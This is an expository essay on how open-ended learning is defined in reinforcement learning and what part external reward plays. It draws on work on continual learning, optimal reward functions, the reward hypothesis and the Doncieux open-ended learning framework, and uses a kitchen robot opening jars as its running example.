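# Open-ended learning in artificial agents: its definitions and the role of external reward

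## Reinforcement learning and the idea of learning without end

Open-ended learning is learning that keeps yielding new skills or knowledge without a fixed final task. The term is used mostly in artificial intelligence research, where engineers usually pick a task, train a system until it does the task well enough, and stop. An open-ended learner would keep learning, and some of what it learned would be useful for purposes its designers never thought of. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, reported that more than 200 machine learning papers used the term in 2022, but found very few attempts to define it. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, still saw no coherent definition. The proposed definitions conflict, mainly over whether every task must bring the learner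 a reward or whether it is enough that an observer keeps seeing something new.

Suppose a company trains a household robot in mock kitchens and then delivers it to a real kitchen that the designers never saw. The drawers stick and the light is bad, but the robot's tasks are ones the designers had in mind, such as clearing the table, putting away the cups and unscrewing a lid. These are familiar tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. Some months later, a member of the household asks the robot to open a preserving jar with a glass lid held down by a wire clamp. Twisting the lid doesn't open it. Opening this jar is an unanticipated task, one that the designers did not have in mind when they built the robot and for which they gave it no practice.

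### States, actions, rewards

Most of the argument about open-ended learning uses the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. The agent is whatever senses and acts, here the robot, and its environment is everything it acts on. At each time step t, the agent is in a state Sₜ (where the arm is, where the jar is, whether the lid is on) and picks an action Aₜ, such as a small turn of a motor. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, Rₜ₊₁, called the reward signal, which the agent learns to increase. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each situation. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, π, which gives each action a probability in each state.

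What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the robot gets a reward of 1 when a lid comes off and 0 at every other step. If the lid comes off at the tenth step, the return from the start is 0.9⁹, about 0.39. If it comes off at the twentieth, the return is 0.9¹⁹, about 0.14. A robot that maximises its return will therefore take the lid off as early as it can.

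*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) defines the standard model of a reinforcement learning problem, the Markov decision process (MDP), as a tuple ⟨S, A, R, p, γ⟩ of states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Q-learning, perhaps the most common of them, updates its estimate after every step. It adds the reward just received to γ times the best value available in the new state, and moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way toward that sum. This fraction is called the step size, and learning stops when it is zero.

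An MDP always has at least one optimal policy, and an agent that has found it has nothing left to learn. This is in tension with the idea of learning without end, though it suits some problems better than a robot's work in a kitchen. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, mention a checkers program that has provably solved the game, so further learning could not raise its win rate. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an interesting environment for a never-ending learner should have no fixed optimal policy. They also object to the assumption, common in work with MDPs, that an agent can reset its world or return to earlier states. A robot that has cracked a jar, for example, cannot return to the moment before. They replace the state with the history, meaning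 the whole sequence of actions and observations so far, and assume almost nothing about how the environment responds to it.

### Goals and options

A policy trained on one reward function learns one task, but a household robot needs to do many. A goal-conditioned agent takes the goal as a second input, so its actions depend on both the state and the goal. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), each goal g has its own reward function r_g, and the agent pursues one goal throughout each attempt. A single network can then learn both "cup on the shelf" and "drawer shut". It can also learn from failure. If the robot aims for the shelf but leaves the cup on the counter, it can treat the attempt as a success at "cup on the counter". The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that this greatly reduces the experience such agents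 need. It also reports strong generalisation to goals that were new to the agent. However, those goals came from a space that somebody had already defined, and a space of positions for cups and plates does not include "clamp released".

The other common extension is the option, a sub-behaviour that can run for many steps. An option consists of an initiation set (the states in which it may start), a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination function that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, "pull the drawer open" could start whenever the gripper is near a handle, and would end when the drawer hits its stop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single motor command is an option that lasts only one step. A higher-level policy chooses among options much as a programmer calls subroutines.

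Engineers can write options by hand, but options matter for open-ended learning when the agent discovers them itself. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovery can take more experience and computation than solving the problem directly. It makes sense for an agent that expects many different tasks in its lifetime and can reuse the options it finds. Even then, an option may not work in a new situation. Their example is a skill for opening doors that fails on a stuck door, which needs a push and a jiggle. The robot's "twist the lid" option would likewise fail on the wire clamp, although "grip the jar" would still be useful.

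### Three sources of the idea

The earliest use of "open-ended" for intelligent machines that Sigaud and colleagues found is in a 1969 paper by A. V. Reader. Reader argues that comparing a machine with people task by task could never prove it intelligent, because people can master an infinite range of tasks. A machine could keep matching people only if its own range were open-ended too. People have such a range because they learn, so the machine must learn as well. Open-endedness here is a property of the range of tasks a machine can master, and learning is how the machine acquires that range. The argument leaves open where the tasks come from and how the machine would find out that it had done one properly.

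In *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (2001), Weng, McClelland and colleagues, a group of roboticists, neuroscientists and psychologists, proposed a new way to program robots. In the traditional method, as they describe it, an engineer starts from a task they understand, then writes a representation and a program to suit it. The group wanted a "developmental program" instead, which cannot be specific to a task "because the tasks are unknown at the time of programming". The programmer does not know what the robot's future owners will teach it. They also call development cumulative, meaning that a robot that has not learned to hold a pen will not learn to write.

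Their own prototype, a robot named SAIL, still received external reward. SAIL explored by itself, but a person encouraged or discouraged its actions by pressing a "good" or "bad" button. Nobody had listed the tasks beforehand, but the person could judge what SAIL did when one came up.

The third source is artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2003), asks under what conditions an evolving system will keep producing novel forms, as Earth's biosphere apparently has for about four billion years. In two such systems, Tierra and Avida, small computer programs copy themselves and compete for processor time. Both produced a rich variety of programs at first, but then the novelty dwindled. Standish measured the complexity of the organisms in one Tierra run of six billion instructions by counting roughly how much of each program's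 code affected its behaviour. The programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but their complexity did not rise. The common explanation was that the organisms soon exhaust a simple environment. Another group had some success by enriching it. They set the organisms in Avida a sequence of arithmetic problems, with extra processor time for solving them, and complexity rose. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) still treats the failure to build models that keep evolving in this way as a sign of serious gaps in the understanding of natural evolution.

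These beginnings suggested two places to look for open-endedness, the environment and the agent. Standish's question is about conditions, and later work in that spirit puts the novelty in the environment. Sigaud and colleagues give the example of POET, a 2019 algorithm that keeps generating harder and more varied obstacle courses while it trains agents to cross them. Weng's proposal puts open-endedness in the agent, which should keep developing in whatever world it finds. Researchers in that line came to rely on intrinsic motivation, a drive such as curiosity that the agent computes from its own knowledge or competence. In the kitchen, the first approach corresponds to a steady supply of new jars, and the second to a robot that explores what the cupboards do. Either can be present without the other, since a robot may learn nothing from an endless supply of jars, and a curious robot in a bare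 room will run out of things to find.

### Lifelong learning and curriculum learning

Several related terms sound like synonyms for open-ended learning. One is lifelong learning, which Sigaud and colleagues use to mean keeping old skills while acquiring new ones. Its opposite is "catastrophic forgetting", in which training a neural network on one task erases what it learned on another. A robot that masters a clamp but can no longer unscrew a lid has failed at lifelong learning. Keeping old skills is surely desirable in an open-ended learner, but it is not enough to make a learner open-ended, since a robot could keep five skills perfectly for ten years and never add a sixth.

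Curriculum learning concerns the order in which an agent learns tasks. For example, it might learn to open screw tops before child-proof caps. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) divides the process into generating intermediate tasks, putting them in sequence, and transferring what the agent learns from one to the next. Curriculum learning differs from open-ended learning in that the designer usually optimises the curriculum "for a single final task", as *An Optimization Framework for Task Sequencing in Curriculum Learning* (2019) puts it. If the final task is removed and the sequence continues, the result looks much like POET.

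Usage is still inconsistent, so readers have to check how each paper uses these terms. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, treat "lifelong" as another name for continual reinforcement learning. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025), a continual agent is expected to do well on every task it has met so far, which makes remembering part of the term's meaning.

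### Agents that never stop learning

Of the ideas related to open-ended learning, continual learning is the closest and has the most exact definition. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) starts from the informal statement that a problem is continual "if the best agents never stop learning". The main task is then to define "stop".

"A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning" treats an agent as a function from histories to action probabilities. It defines learning relative to a set of simple agents, called the basis. For a neural network of fixed design, the basis could be every possible setting of its weights, each setting being one fixed way to behave. A learning rule picks a member of the basis after each new piece of experience, as training does when it adjusts the weights. The basis "generates" any agent that results from such switching.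 An agent has "reached" the basis, and its search can end, if there is some possible history after which it behaves like a single member of the basis for ever. A continual learning agent is one that the basis generates and that never reaches the basis. A continual reinforcement learning problem is one in which every optimal agent, among those available, is a continual learning agent.

Abel and colleagues' first example uses an environment that switches between several MDPs with different rewards and transitions. At every step, the active MDP changes with probability 0.001, and the agent cannot see which one is active. Each MDP has its own best policy, so any policy the agent settles on will eventually be wrong. The researchers ran two versions of Q-learning on ten such MDPs, 250 times each. The step size stayed at 0.1 in one version and shrank to zero in the other. The version with the constant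 step size kept learning and earned more reward on average, which they call unsurprising.

The example also shows what concerns Sigaud and colleagues. An agent could cycle through the ten MDPs and their ten best policies forever, counting as a continual learner throughout, yet produce nothing new after the early stages. Similarly, if two people take turns at home and want the cups in different cupboards, a kitchen robot that cannot tell who is in will keep correcting itself for as long as it runs, but we would not say that its abilities are growing.

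Sigaud and colleagues further argue that if the environment only repeats itself, a capable agent could learn all the solutions and then stop learning. To rule this out, they think, Abel and colleagues must be tacitly assuming that the agent forgets. That seems a little unfair, because the definition is relative to the basis, and Abel and colleagues prove that changing the basis can turn a continual problem into an ordinary one. If the basis includes the best policy of the form "work out which of the ten is running, then play its solution", an agent that follows that policy has already converged. Abel and colleagues' defence is that designers do not choose the basis freely, because memory and computing power limit what they can build. An agent too small to hold ten solutions would have to keep relearning them for ever. This defence explains why learning might never stop, but it does not show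 that the learning produces anything new, so that part of the objection stands.

The definition depends on reward, because the "best" agents are those that score highest on a measure computed from rewards. Abel and colleagues assume that a reward function captures every goal an agent may have. They take no position on whether that function is part of the agent or the reward arrives with each observation as a special number. For the robot with the jar, the reward could come from a program in its own memory that registers a loosened clamp, or from a person at the table who presses the "good" button.

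## What makes a reward external

Either of these rewards could be called external or internal. An engineer wrote the program that registers a loosened clamp, but it runs inside the robot. The person judges the result from outside the robot, but the robot's own sensors and software turn the button press into a number. The word "external" conflates who wrote the reward function (its origin), where the computation happens (its location), and whether the result depends on the world or on what the agent knows (its content).

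### Origin, location and content

Origin, location and content are properties of the reward function, not of the reward signal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) note in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the signal's source and meaning are irrelevant to the theory and algorithms of reinforcement learning. An agent can receive the signal without containing the function. Weng's robot SAIL had an input for "good" and "bad", but the rule for choosing between them was in the trainer's mind.

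Origin is the hardest of the three to pin down. A robot may set itself the goal of opening a clamp, but somebody programmed its goal generator, and everything in a machine has an outside origin if traced back far enough. It is more useful to ask who or what chose a particular reward function than who built the mechanism that chose it.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) offers a fairly clean test of a reward's location. It calls a goal "subjective" if the agent's observations include the reward or allow the agent to compute it, and "objective" if an outside observer has to supply the reward separately.

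Many researchers in developmental robotics classify a reward as external by its content, meaning what it measures. Sigaud and colleagues describe extrinsic motivations such as hunger as monitoring the state of the body, and intrinsic ones as monitoring gains in information. The body therefore counts as part of the world. One test of a reward's content is whether the reward changes when the agent's knowledge changes but the world does not. A game awards the same points for the hundredth identical move as for the first, whereas a curiosity bonus for opening a drawer shrinks as the drawer becomes familiar.

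People often confuse externality with two other properties. A reward function may be fixed in advance, meaning it is complete before the agent starts, and it may also be task-specific, meaning it scores success at one particular task.

| Reward | Origin | Location | Content | Fixed in advance? | Task-specific? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | The game's makers | Outside, in the game | The world | Yes | Yes |
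| User's approval | The user | Outside, in the user's head | The world, as the user judges it | No | No |
| Battery-level drive | The robot's designers | Inside | The world (the robot's body) | Yes | Only if staying charged counts as a task |
| Curiosity bonus | The designers | Inside | The agent's knowledge | The formula is, though its values shift with learning | No |
| Self-set goal | The agent, through a generator that designers wrote | Inside | Usually the world | No | Yes |

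Researchers tend to group curiosity bonuses and self-set goals together as "intrinsic", although all they have in common is that they come from inside the agent. A user's approval is external in all three senses, but it is neither fixed in advance nor tied to one task. One can therefore object to writing a separate reward function for every task before the robot leaves the factory without objecting to external reward in general.

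### The internal environment

In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, a "critic" in the environment watches the agent and issues the reward. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in an earlier paper also called *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, redrew the diagram with animals in mind. An animal's reward signals come from processes in its own brain, so the critic is in its head. They split the environment into an external part and an "internal environment", which contains the critic and the rest of the motivational system. The agent is then only the part that makes decisions. A pat on the head, like the button on the kitchen robot, provides a stimulus from the external environment, which the internal environment converts into reward.

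They made the change because engineers usually write a special reward function for each problem, such as 1 for a win at backgammon and 0 for a loss, whereas an organism's motivational system should not need a redesign for each new problem. To show what could replace these special functions, they put a simulated agent in a playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. Changes in light and sound counted as interesting events. The first time one happened, the agent began to learn an option, or skill, for bringing it about. Each time the event occurred, the agent received a reward, which was larger the worse it had predicted the event. Making the monkey cry out took 14 basic actions, but far fewer if the agent already had skills for the light, the music and the bell. The rewards for these events were internal in location and content but external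 in origin, because the designers had decided that changes in light and sound were interesting.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) concluded in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that all rewards are internal, so distinguishing internal from external rewards is not useful. This seems right for explaining animal motivation, since the brain generates the reward for both eating and exploring. For a robot, the source of the reward still matters in practice, because a robot alone in a house can get reward from its battery gauge but not from a person's approval.

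### Rewards derived from fitness

If every reward comes from inside the animal, something must explain why animals have the rewards they do. Singh and colleagues looked to evolution, and in 2010 they wrote the answer as a formula:

r* = arg max over r in R of E_{e∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r), e⟩} [F(h)]

Here A is a learning agent, R is the set of reward functions it could use, and P is a probability distribution over environments. Running the agent with reward function r in environment e produces a lifetime history h. The fitness function F scores the whole history, for example by the number of meals eaten. The optimal reward function r* is the one that leads to the highest average fitness. The agent never observes F and spends its lifetime trying to increase the reward it gets from r.

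The obvious candidate for r is fitness itself, with a reward for every meal. This "fitness-based" reward belongs to R, so r* can never do worse, but it can do much better. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a grid of three corridors with three squares each. A worm sits at the far end of one corridor, and the bird can sense it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The reward is a weighted sum of two quantities. One is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The other is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place, so it favours doing what the bird has not done lately. The averages over 200 environments were:

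| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on not repeating | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A simulated bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its life. It planned with a learned model that ignored where it had recently been, so it got stuck where the model predicted food because the bird had found food there before. Even random movement did over 50 times better, which suggests that the poor model accounts for much of the bird's failure to find food. Singh and colleagues accept this, and say that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked would presumably need less intrinsic reward to keep exploring.

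One creature in the 2009 experiments could not eat while thirsty, and its fitness depended only on eating. The best of 3,240 reward functions penalised thirst, although drinking added nothing to fitness directly. Much larger rewards for not being thirsty did worse because they kept the creature from eating. The same kind of search produced both the penalty for thirst, which looks extrinsic, and a reward for not repeating oneself, which looks intrinsic. Singh and colleagues conclude that the difference between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards is one of degree, and depends on how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to fitness.

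Another of their experiments bears more closely on open-ended learning. An agent lived for 20,000 steps in a space with two boxes, and food appeared in the boxes only in the second half of its life. The best reward function they found favoured opening boxes from the start, so the agent "played" with them for 10,000 steps and was ready when the food came. The agent learned before the task arrived, but it did not anticipate the task. The search had chosen its reward function by testing each candidate on whole lifetimes, including the half with food.

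All these results depend on reward serving two purposes, which *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes. A reward can define the task, and it can also provide "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task. In the worm experiment, fitness defines the task, and the reward for not repeating serves almost entirely to help the agent learn it. Someone who says that an agent needs no external reward may mean only that it needs no external bread crumbs.

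### Rewards that change across generations

The optimal reward stays the same for an agent's whole life. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, studied a population whose reward functions kept changing. The creatures, called Ents, live for up to 200 simulated seconds, eat plants, reproduce, and share one policy that reinforcement learning keeps updating. Each Ent's reward is a weighted sum of seven terms: food eaten, offspring, pain, and changes in its holdings of four "currencies". The weight on pain is fixed. For every other term, a mother compares the reward she has received with an inherited expectation for her age, and passes on a slightly larger weight if she has received more than expected or a slightly smaller one if she has received less. This process is separate from the ordinary genetic evolution of traits such as body size, which Bailey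 could switch on or off.

The main test used coins, one of the currencies, which the Ents had learned to collect even though coins did not benefit them. With a fixed policy and fixed rewards, a supply of up to 30 coins every 10 seconds was harmless, but at 50 or more the population always died out because the Ents spent their time on coins instead of food and reproduction. Bailey then raised the supply steadily from 10 coins to well past the lethal level, at two different rates.

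With fixed reward weights, every population died out, whether or not the Ents kept learning and whether or not their genes evolved. Bailey says learning alone failed because it always serves the same reward function. When the weights changed but genes did not evolve, 10 of 12 populations survived the faster increase and 8 of 10 survived the slower one. The average weight on coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.04 or less. Adding genetic evolution to the changing weights did not help. All 12 populations died under the faster increase, and 9 of 12 survived the slower one.

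In another test, the Ents had never encountered coins and began with a coin weight of 0.001. The weight stayed near zero when coins were useless, but rose to its maximum of 1 when they supplied energy and made reproduction more likely. This comes close to an agent acquiring a reward for something new, but the formula already included a term for coins. The Ents could change how much each item on Bailey's list mattered but could not add items. Bailey acknowledges that a complete approach would also find and reward new actions.

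### The case for a single given reward

Perhaps one well-chosen reward could cover every task, without anyone having to add more. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. If so, new tasks never require abandoning reward, since some reward function expresses each of them.

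*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) goes further than the reward hypothesis, which is about what rewards can express. It proposes that pursuing a single reward in a rich enough environment can produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness must learn to recognise dirty utensils, remember where things are, follow conversations that suggest a mess is coming, and persuade small children to make less mess. Nobody has to write a separate reward for any of these abilities. Silver and colleagues also expect many different rewards to lead to similar abilities, so the choice of reward may not matter very much for intelligence.

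This is a serious answer to the problem of unanticipated tasks. A robot rewarded for cleanliness cannot wash the inside of a closed jar, so it has a reason to work out how to open the wire clamp, even though its designers never thought of clamps. The answer is weaker when a request does not serve the given reward. If someone wants the jar open in order to eat the plums, the robot keeps things cleaner by leaving it shut. The natural reply is to choose a broader reward. Silver and colleagues allow for one that comes from human feedback, which can capture goals of the kind "I'll know it when I see it". If the user's approval is its reward, the robot has a reason to open the jar for washing or for plums.

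Silver and Sutton developed this line in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want rewards to come from measurable consequences in the world, with users able to influence which measurements count. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. Sutton's OaK architecture, also from 2025, addresses the worry that one reward gives an agent too little guidance. The designer supplies a single reward, and the agent creates its own subproblems, each aimed at bringing about some feature of its experience without disregarding the main reward. The agent learns an option for each subproblem and a model of what the option does, and then plans with them. Opening the clamp could be a subproblem the agent sets for itself, while the main reward still comes from outside. On this view, an agent can set its own goals even when its main reward is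 given, but it remains disputed whether those goals must ultimately serve that reward.

### What a reward function cannot express

The reward hypothesis is not true without conditions. Suppose a household wants its robot to use one cloth for the counter and the other for the floor, and does not mind which is which. The robot has a green cloth and a blue one, and cleans the counter, then the floor, then the counter again, without end. Its state is just "at the counter" or "at the floor". A Markov reward may depend only on the current state and action (or on the state that follows), so let C be the reward for the cloth it uses on the counter and F the reward for the cloth it uses on the floor. A robot that keeps to one choice in each place has the return

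(C + γF) / (1 − γ²)

Green on the counter and blue on the floor must score higher than green on both. The counter reward is the same in each case, so the floor reward, F, must be higher for blue than for green. But blue on the counter and green on the floor must also score higher than blue on both, which requires F to be higher for green than for blue. No numbers satisfy both conditions. This is a version of the two-state task for which Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward exists. Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, when any direction will do.

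Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks were inexpressible. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. A designer who does not know which kitchen the robot will enter may therefore have no reward function that is right for every possible kitchen, even for a familiar task. This is a worst-case result, and when a shared function exists for a finite set of known environments, their algorithm finds it.

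The cloth problem has an easy repair, which is to include the last cloth used in the robot's state. The reward can then favour a change of cloth. What fails is a reward that looks only at the present moment, and Bowling and colleagues work out exactly what such a reward requires. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and prove that a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

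- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into both sides, with the same probability, does not change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1.

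They introduced the last condition, which gives the value u of a history the form of a return, u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Under this condition, an earlier event can weaken or cancel a later preference but never reverse it. This rules out the cloths example, where the choice of cloth for the counter reverses the household's preference for the floor. With only the other four conditions, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the entire history, and computing it may need more memory than any real agent or observer has.

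Other goals, such as "Clean as fast as you can, provided that average breakages stay below a limit", can violate two of the earlier conditions, independence and continuity. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022), a reply to Silver and colleagues, also criticizes the use of a single number for reward. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that preferences that violate these conditions are irrational. That answer is persuasive for transitivity, but less persuasive for a household that wants to limit breakages.

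Completeness may be the most demanding condition for a robot that will meet unanticipated tasks. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing a reward function from preferences, but the preferences must cover every possible history, including histories with a kind of jar the robot's designers never imagined.

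## Open-ended learning defined as solving a stream of rewarded tasks

A designer could avoid ranking every possible history by leaving the reward function unfinished and letting the robot work it out from the rewards it later receives. Doncieux, Filliat and colleagues (2018) built a definition on this idea in *Open-Ended Learning*. Their agent meets an unbounded sequence of tasks that its designers did not know about. It starts with only low-level perception and action, and receives an external reward when it faces a task. It must then find out which features of the world matter, what actions to choose among and what the reward was for. It then has an MDP and can apply ordinary reinforcement learning.

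Doncieux and colleagues give this work to the agent instead of an engineer because of three assumptions:

1. No single state space and action space can efficiently represent all the decisions an open-ended learner will face. For each task k, the agent needs to build an MDP, Mₖ.
2. The agent has to build these MDPs on the fly.
3. Once an MDP is complete, the agent's reinforcement learning algorithms are good enough to solve the task.

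They add that several tasks may share a representation and that one task may have several representations, so the framework doesn't require a completely new MDP for every jar.

### The reward received and the reward function

The agent's only information about task k is rₖ(t), the reward value it observes at time t. Defining an MDP, however, requires a full reward function, Rₖ. Doncieux and colleagues distinguish the two because the agent may not know which state a reward belongs to.

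Suppose a person presses the "good" button just as the kitchen robot gets the lid off a screw-top jar. At that moment the gripper is also closed, the jar is on the left of the counter and the tap is running. From the reward alone, the robot can't tell whether the person is rewarding the open lid or one of these other conditions. Attaching the reward to the whole camera image helps little, because exactly the same image will hardly ever come back. The robot needs a state space that groups the rewarded moments together and separates them from the others. It can then learn Rₖ as a model of rₖ.

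rₖ comes from outside the agent, while Rₖ is the agent's guess about what earns the reward, which can be wrong. The definition requires an external reward for each task, but nobody has to write the reward function in advance. This matters for Sigaud and colleagues' objection that designers cannot supply reward functions for tasks they cannot anticipate.

### States, actions and skills

In this framework, a state is a description of the robot's situation that suits how it makes decisions. A good description is Markov, contains enough information to improve the policy, lets the robot apply what it has learned to similar new states, and has few dimensions.

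A goal function, written R̂, returns true if the agent is in a goal state and false otherwise. A task does not need a goal function, since its reward may come in degrees, but every action does. An action {π, R̂, tₘₐₓ} consists of a policy, a goal function and a time limit, and it succeeds only if the policy brings the agent to a goal state in time. An action is similar to an option, but an option needs only a condition for stopping, not a goal to reach. The policy uses lower-level actions, which have their own policies, and so on down to motor commands.

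A motor skill takes a starting state and a target state and returns the action most likely to get from the first to the second. For example, turning a lid by 90 degrees is an action, while being able to turn it from any angle to any other is a motor skill.

Representational redescription, an idea from the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, turns existing state and action spaces into new ones that fit the task better. The new spaces also have to suit the robot's learning algorithm. For example, an algorithm that tries every action in every state needs short lists of states and actions.

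The definition of open-ended learning combines these parts. The agent starts with a state space S₀ of raw sensor values, an action space A₀ of motor commands, and a learning process P. It builds state spaces, action spaces and motor skills that meet four conditions:

1. The state space helps the agent interpret the reward, so that it can learn an Rₖ that models rₖ.
2. The action space lets the agent control the state through motor skills.
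3. The two spaces make the agent's path through the states as predictable as possible.
4. With these spaces, P can converge to a policy that maximises rₖ.

None of the conditions mentions novelty or requires the process to continue. An agent that built one good MDP for one task would meet all four. The learning is open-ended because the supply of tasks is unbounded.

### From pixels to a twist

For the kitchen robot, S₀ might consist of its joint positions and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as 150,528 numbers. A₀ might be a set of motor speeds that the robot can change 20 times a second. The robot tries different movements on a screw-top jar until the lid has come off and the person has pressed "good" at least once.

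The robot compares the rewarded attempts with the others and finds that the lid had turned a long way before each reward. It meets the first condition by compressing the image into one number, the lid angle, and learning an Rₖ that is 1 when the angle reaches 540 degrees and 0 otherwise.

To control the lid's angle, the robot builds an action called "twist". Its policy is to grip the lid, rotate the wrist, let go and bring the wrist back. Its goal function is true when the lid has turned 90 degrees from its starting position, and its time limit is three seconds. Similar actions for other angles give the robot a motor skill, which meets the second condition.

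A twist from 90 degrees nearly always ends at 180, but the gripper slips if the lid is wet. Lid angle alone therefore doesn't predict what a twist will do, so the robot adds "wet or dry" to the state to meet the third condition. The seven lid angles, each wet or dry, now make 14 states. Q-learning can easily handle an MDP of this size, so the fourth condition holds too. If a twist takes two seconds, opening a dry jar takes six decisions instead of 240 motor commands.

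Now the robot gets the jar with the wire clamp. It twists the lid, but the lid angle stays at zero. Eventually the gripper catches the wire by chance, the clamp springs open and the person presses "good". The lid angle was zero both before and after the reward, so no function of lid angle can explain the reward. The robot has to redescribe the situation with a new state feature, "clamp open or closed", and a new action, "lift the wire". It can build this action partly from the "grip the jar" action it already has.

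The steps would be less neatly ordered than in the example. The robot needs suitable actions to collect images of a turning lid, but it also needs some idea of the lid's angle to tell whether an action turned the lid. Doncieux and colleagues list learning states, actions and policy together as one of eight challenges.

### Exploring before the reward arrives

The robot has no reward to interpret until its gripper catches the wire. This problem, called sparse reward, is worst at the start, when the robot has only raw sensor values and motor commands. An arm that moves at random rarely touches an object. Doncieux and colleagues suggest "motor babbling", in which the robot tries out movements to see what they do, or a search that favours behaviour unlike what it has done before.

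Both depend on intrinsic motivation, which complements the external reward in this framework. It helps the agent decide which skills to learn and in what order, collect data for building state spaces, and focus on skills it can learn. It also gives the agent something to do between tasks, when no external reward can guide its choices.

Sigaud and colleagues object that this framework derives goals and motivations from reward, whereas work on intrinsic motivation derives goals from motivations and rewards from reaching goals. The objection is right about tasks, since the framework defines each one by its external reward. It is less fair about motor skills, where the reward for reaching a target state is intrinsic.

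Another challenge is detecting a change of task. Suppose the person stops rewarding the robot for opening jars and starts rewarding it for closing them, without telling it. The robot's Rₖ then makes wrong predictions. But Rₖ also failed on the clamped jar, when the person still wanted jars open and the robot's state space lacked a feature. A failed prediction could mean either a new task or a poor description of the old one, and the framework has no rule for deciding which. Even if the robot could tell, it would have to decide whether to keep working on a task whose reward had disappeared for a while. As its stock of MDPs grew, it would also have to find the ones that could help with a new task.

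### What the DREAM project built

Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues (2020), in *DREAM Architecture*, turned parts of the framework into software modules for robots. DREAM stands for Deferred Restructuring of Experience in Autonomous Machines. In the design's three loops, the robot carries out policies it knows, learns new policies from a given representation and, most slowly, builds new representations. Some modules need the robot to act in the world, which takes time and wears out parts. The "dreaming" modules instead work on stored data or in a model of the world.

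One experiment tested whether a robot could build a state space from images. A simulated arm had to touch a button at a random place on a table. It received 1 for touching the button, −1 for moving its gripper out of the camera's view, and 0 otherwise. A neural network compressed each image into a short list of numbers. The group trained one part of the list to reconstruct the image and predict the reward, so that it would capture the button's position. They trained the other part to identify the action taken between two successive images, so that it would capture the position of the hand. After three million steps of reinforcement learning, the average rewards per attempt were:

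| What the policy used | Mean reward (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| True positions of hand and button | 4.92 ± 0.10 |
| Learned states | 4.90 ± 0.14 |
| States trained only to reconstruct the image | 4.84 ± 0.14 |
| Raw pixels | 4.78 ± 0.15 |
| Random features of the image | 2.17 ± 0.44 |

The policy performed almost as well with the learned states as with the true positions, and it learned faster than with other states built without supervision. Raw pixels also worked nearly as well in the end, so the arm did not need a special state space to solve this task. A network trained only to predict reward became little more than a detector for "hand on button", which is a good reason for the definition to require control and predictability as well as an interpretation of the reward.

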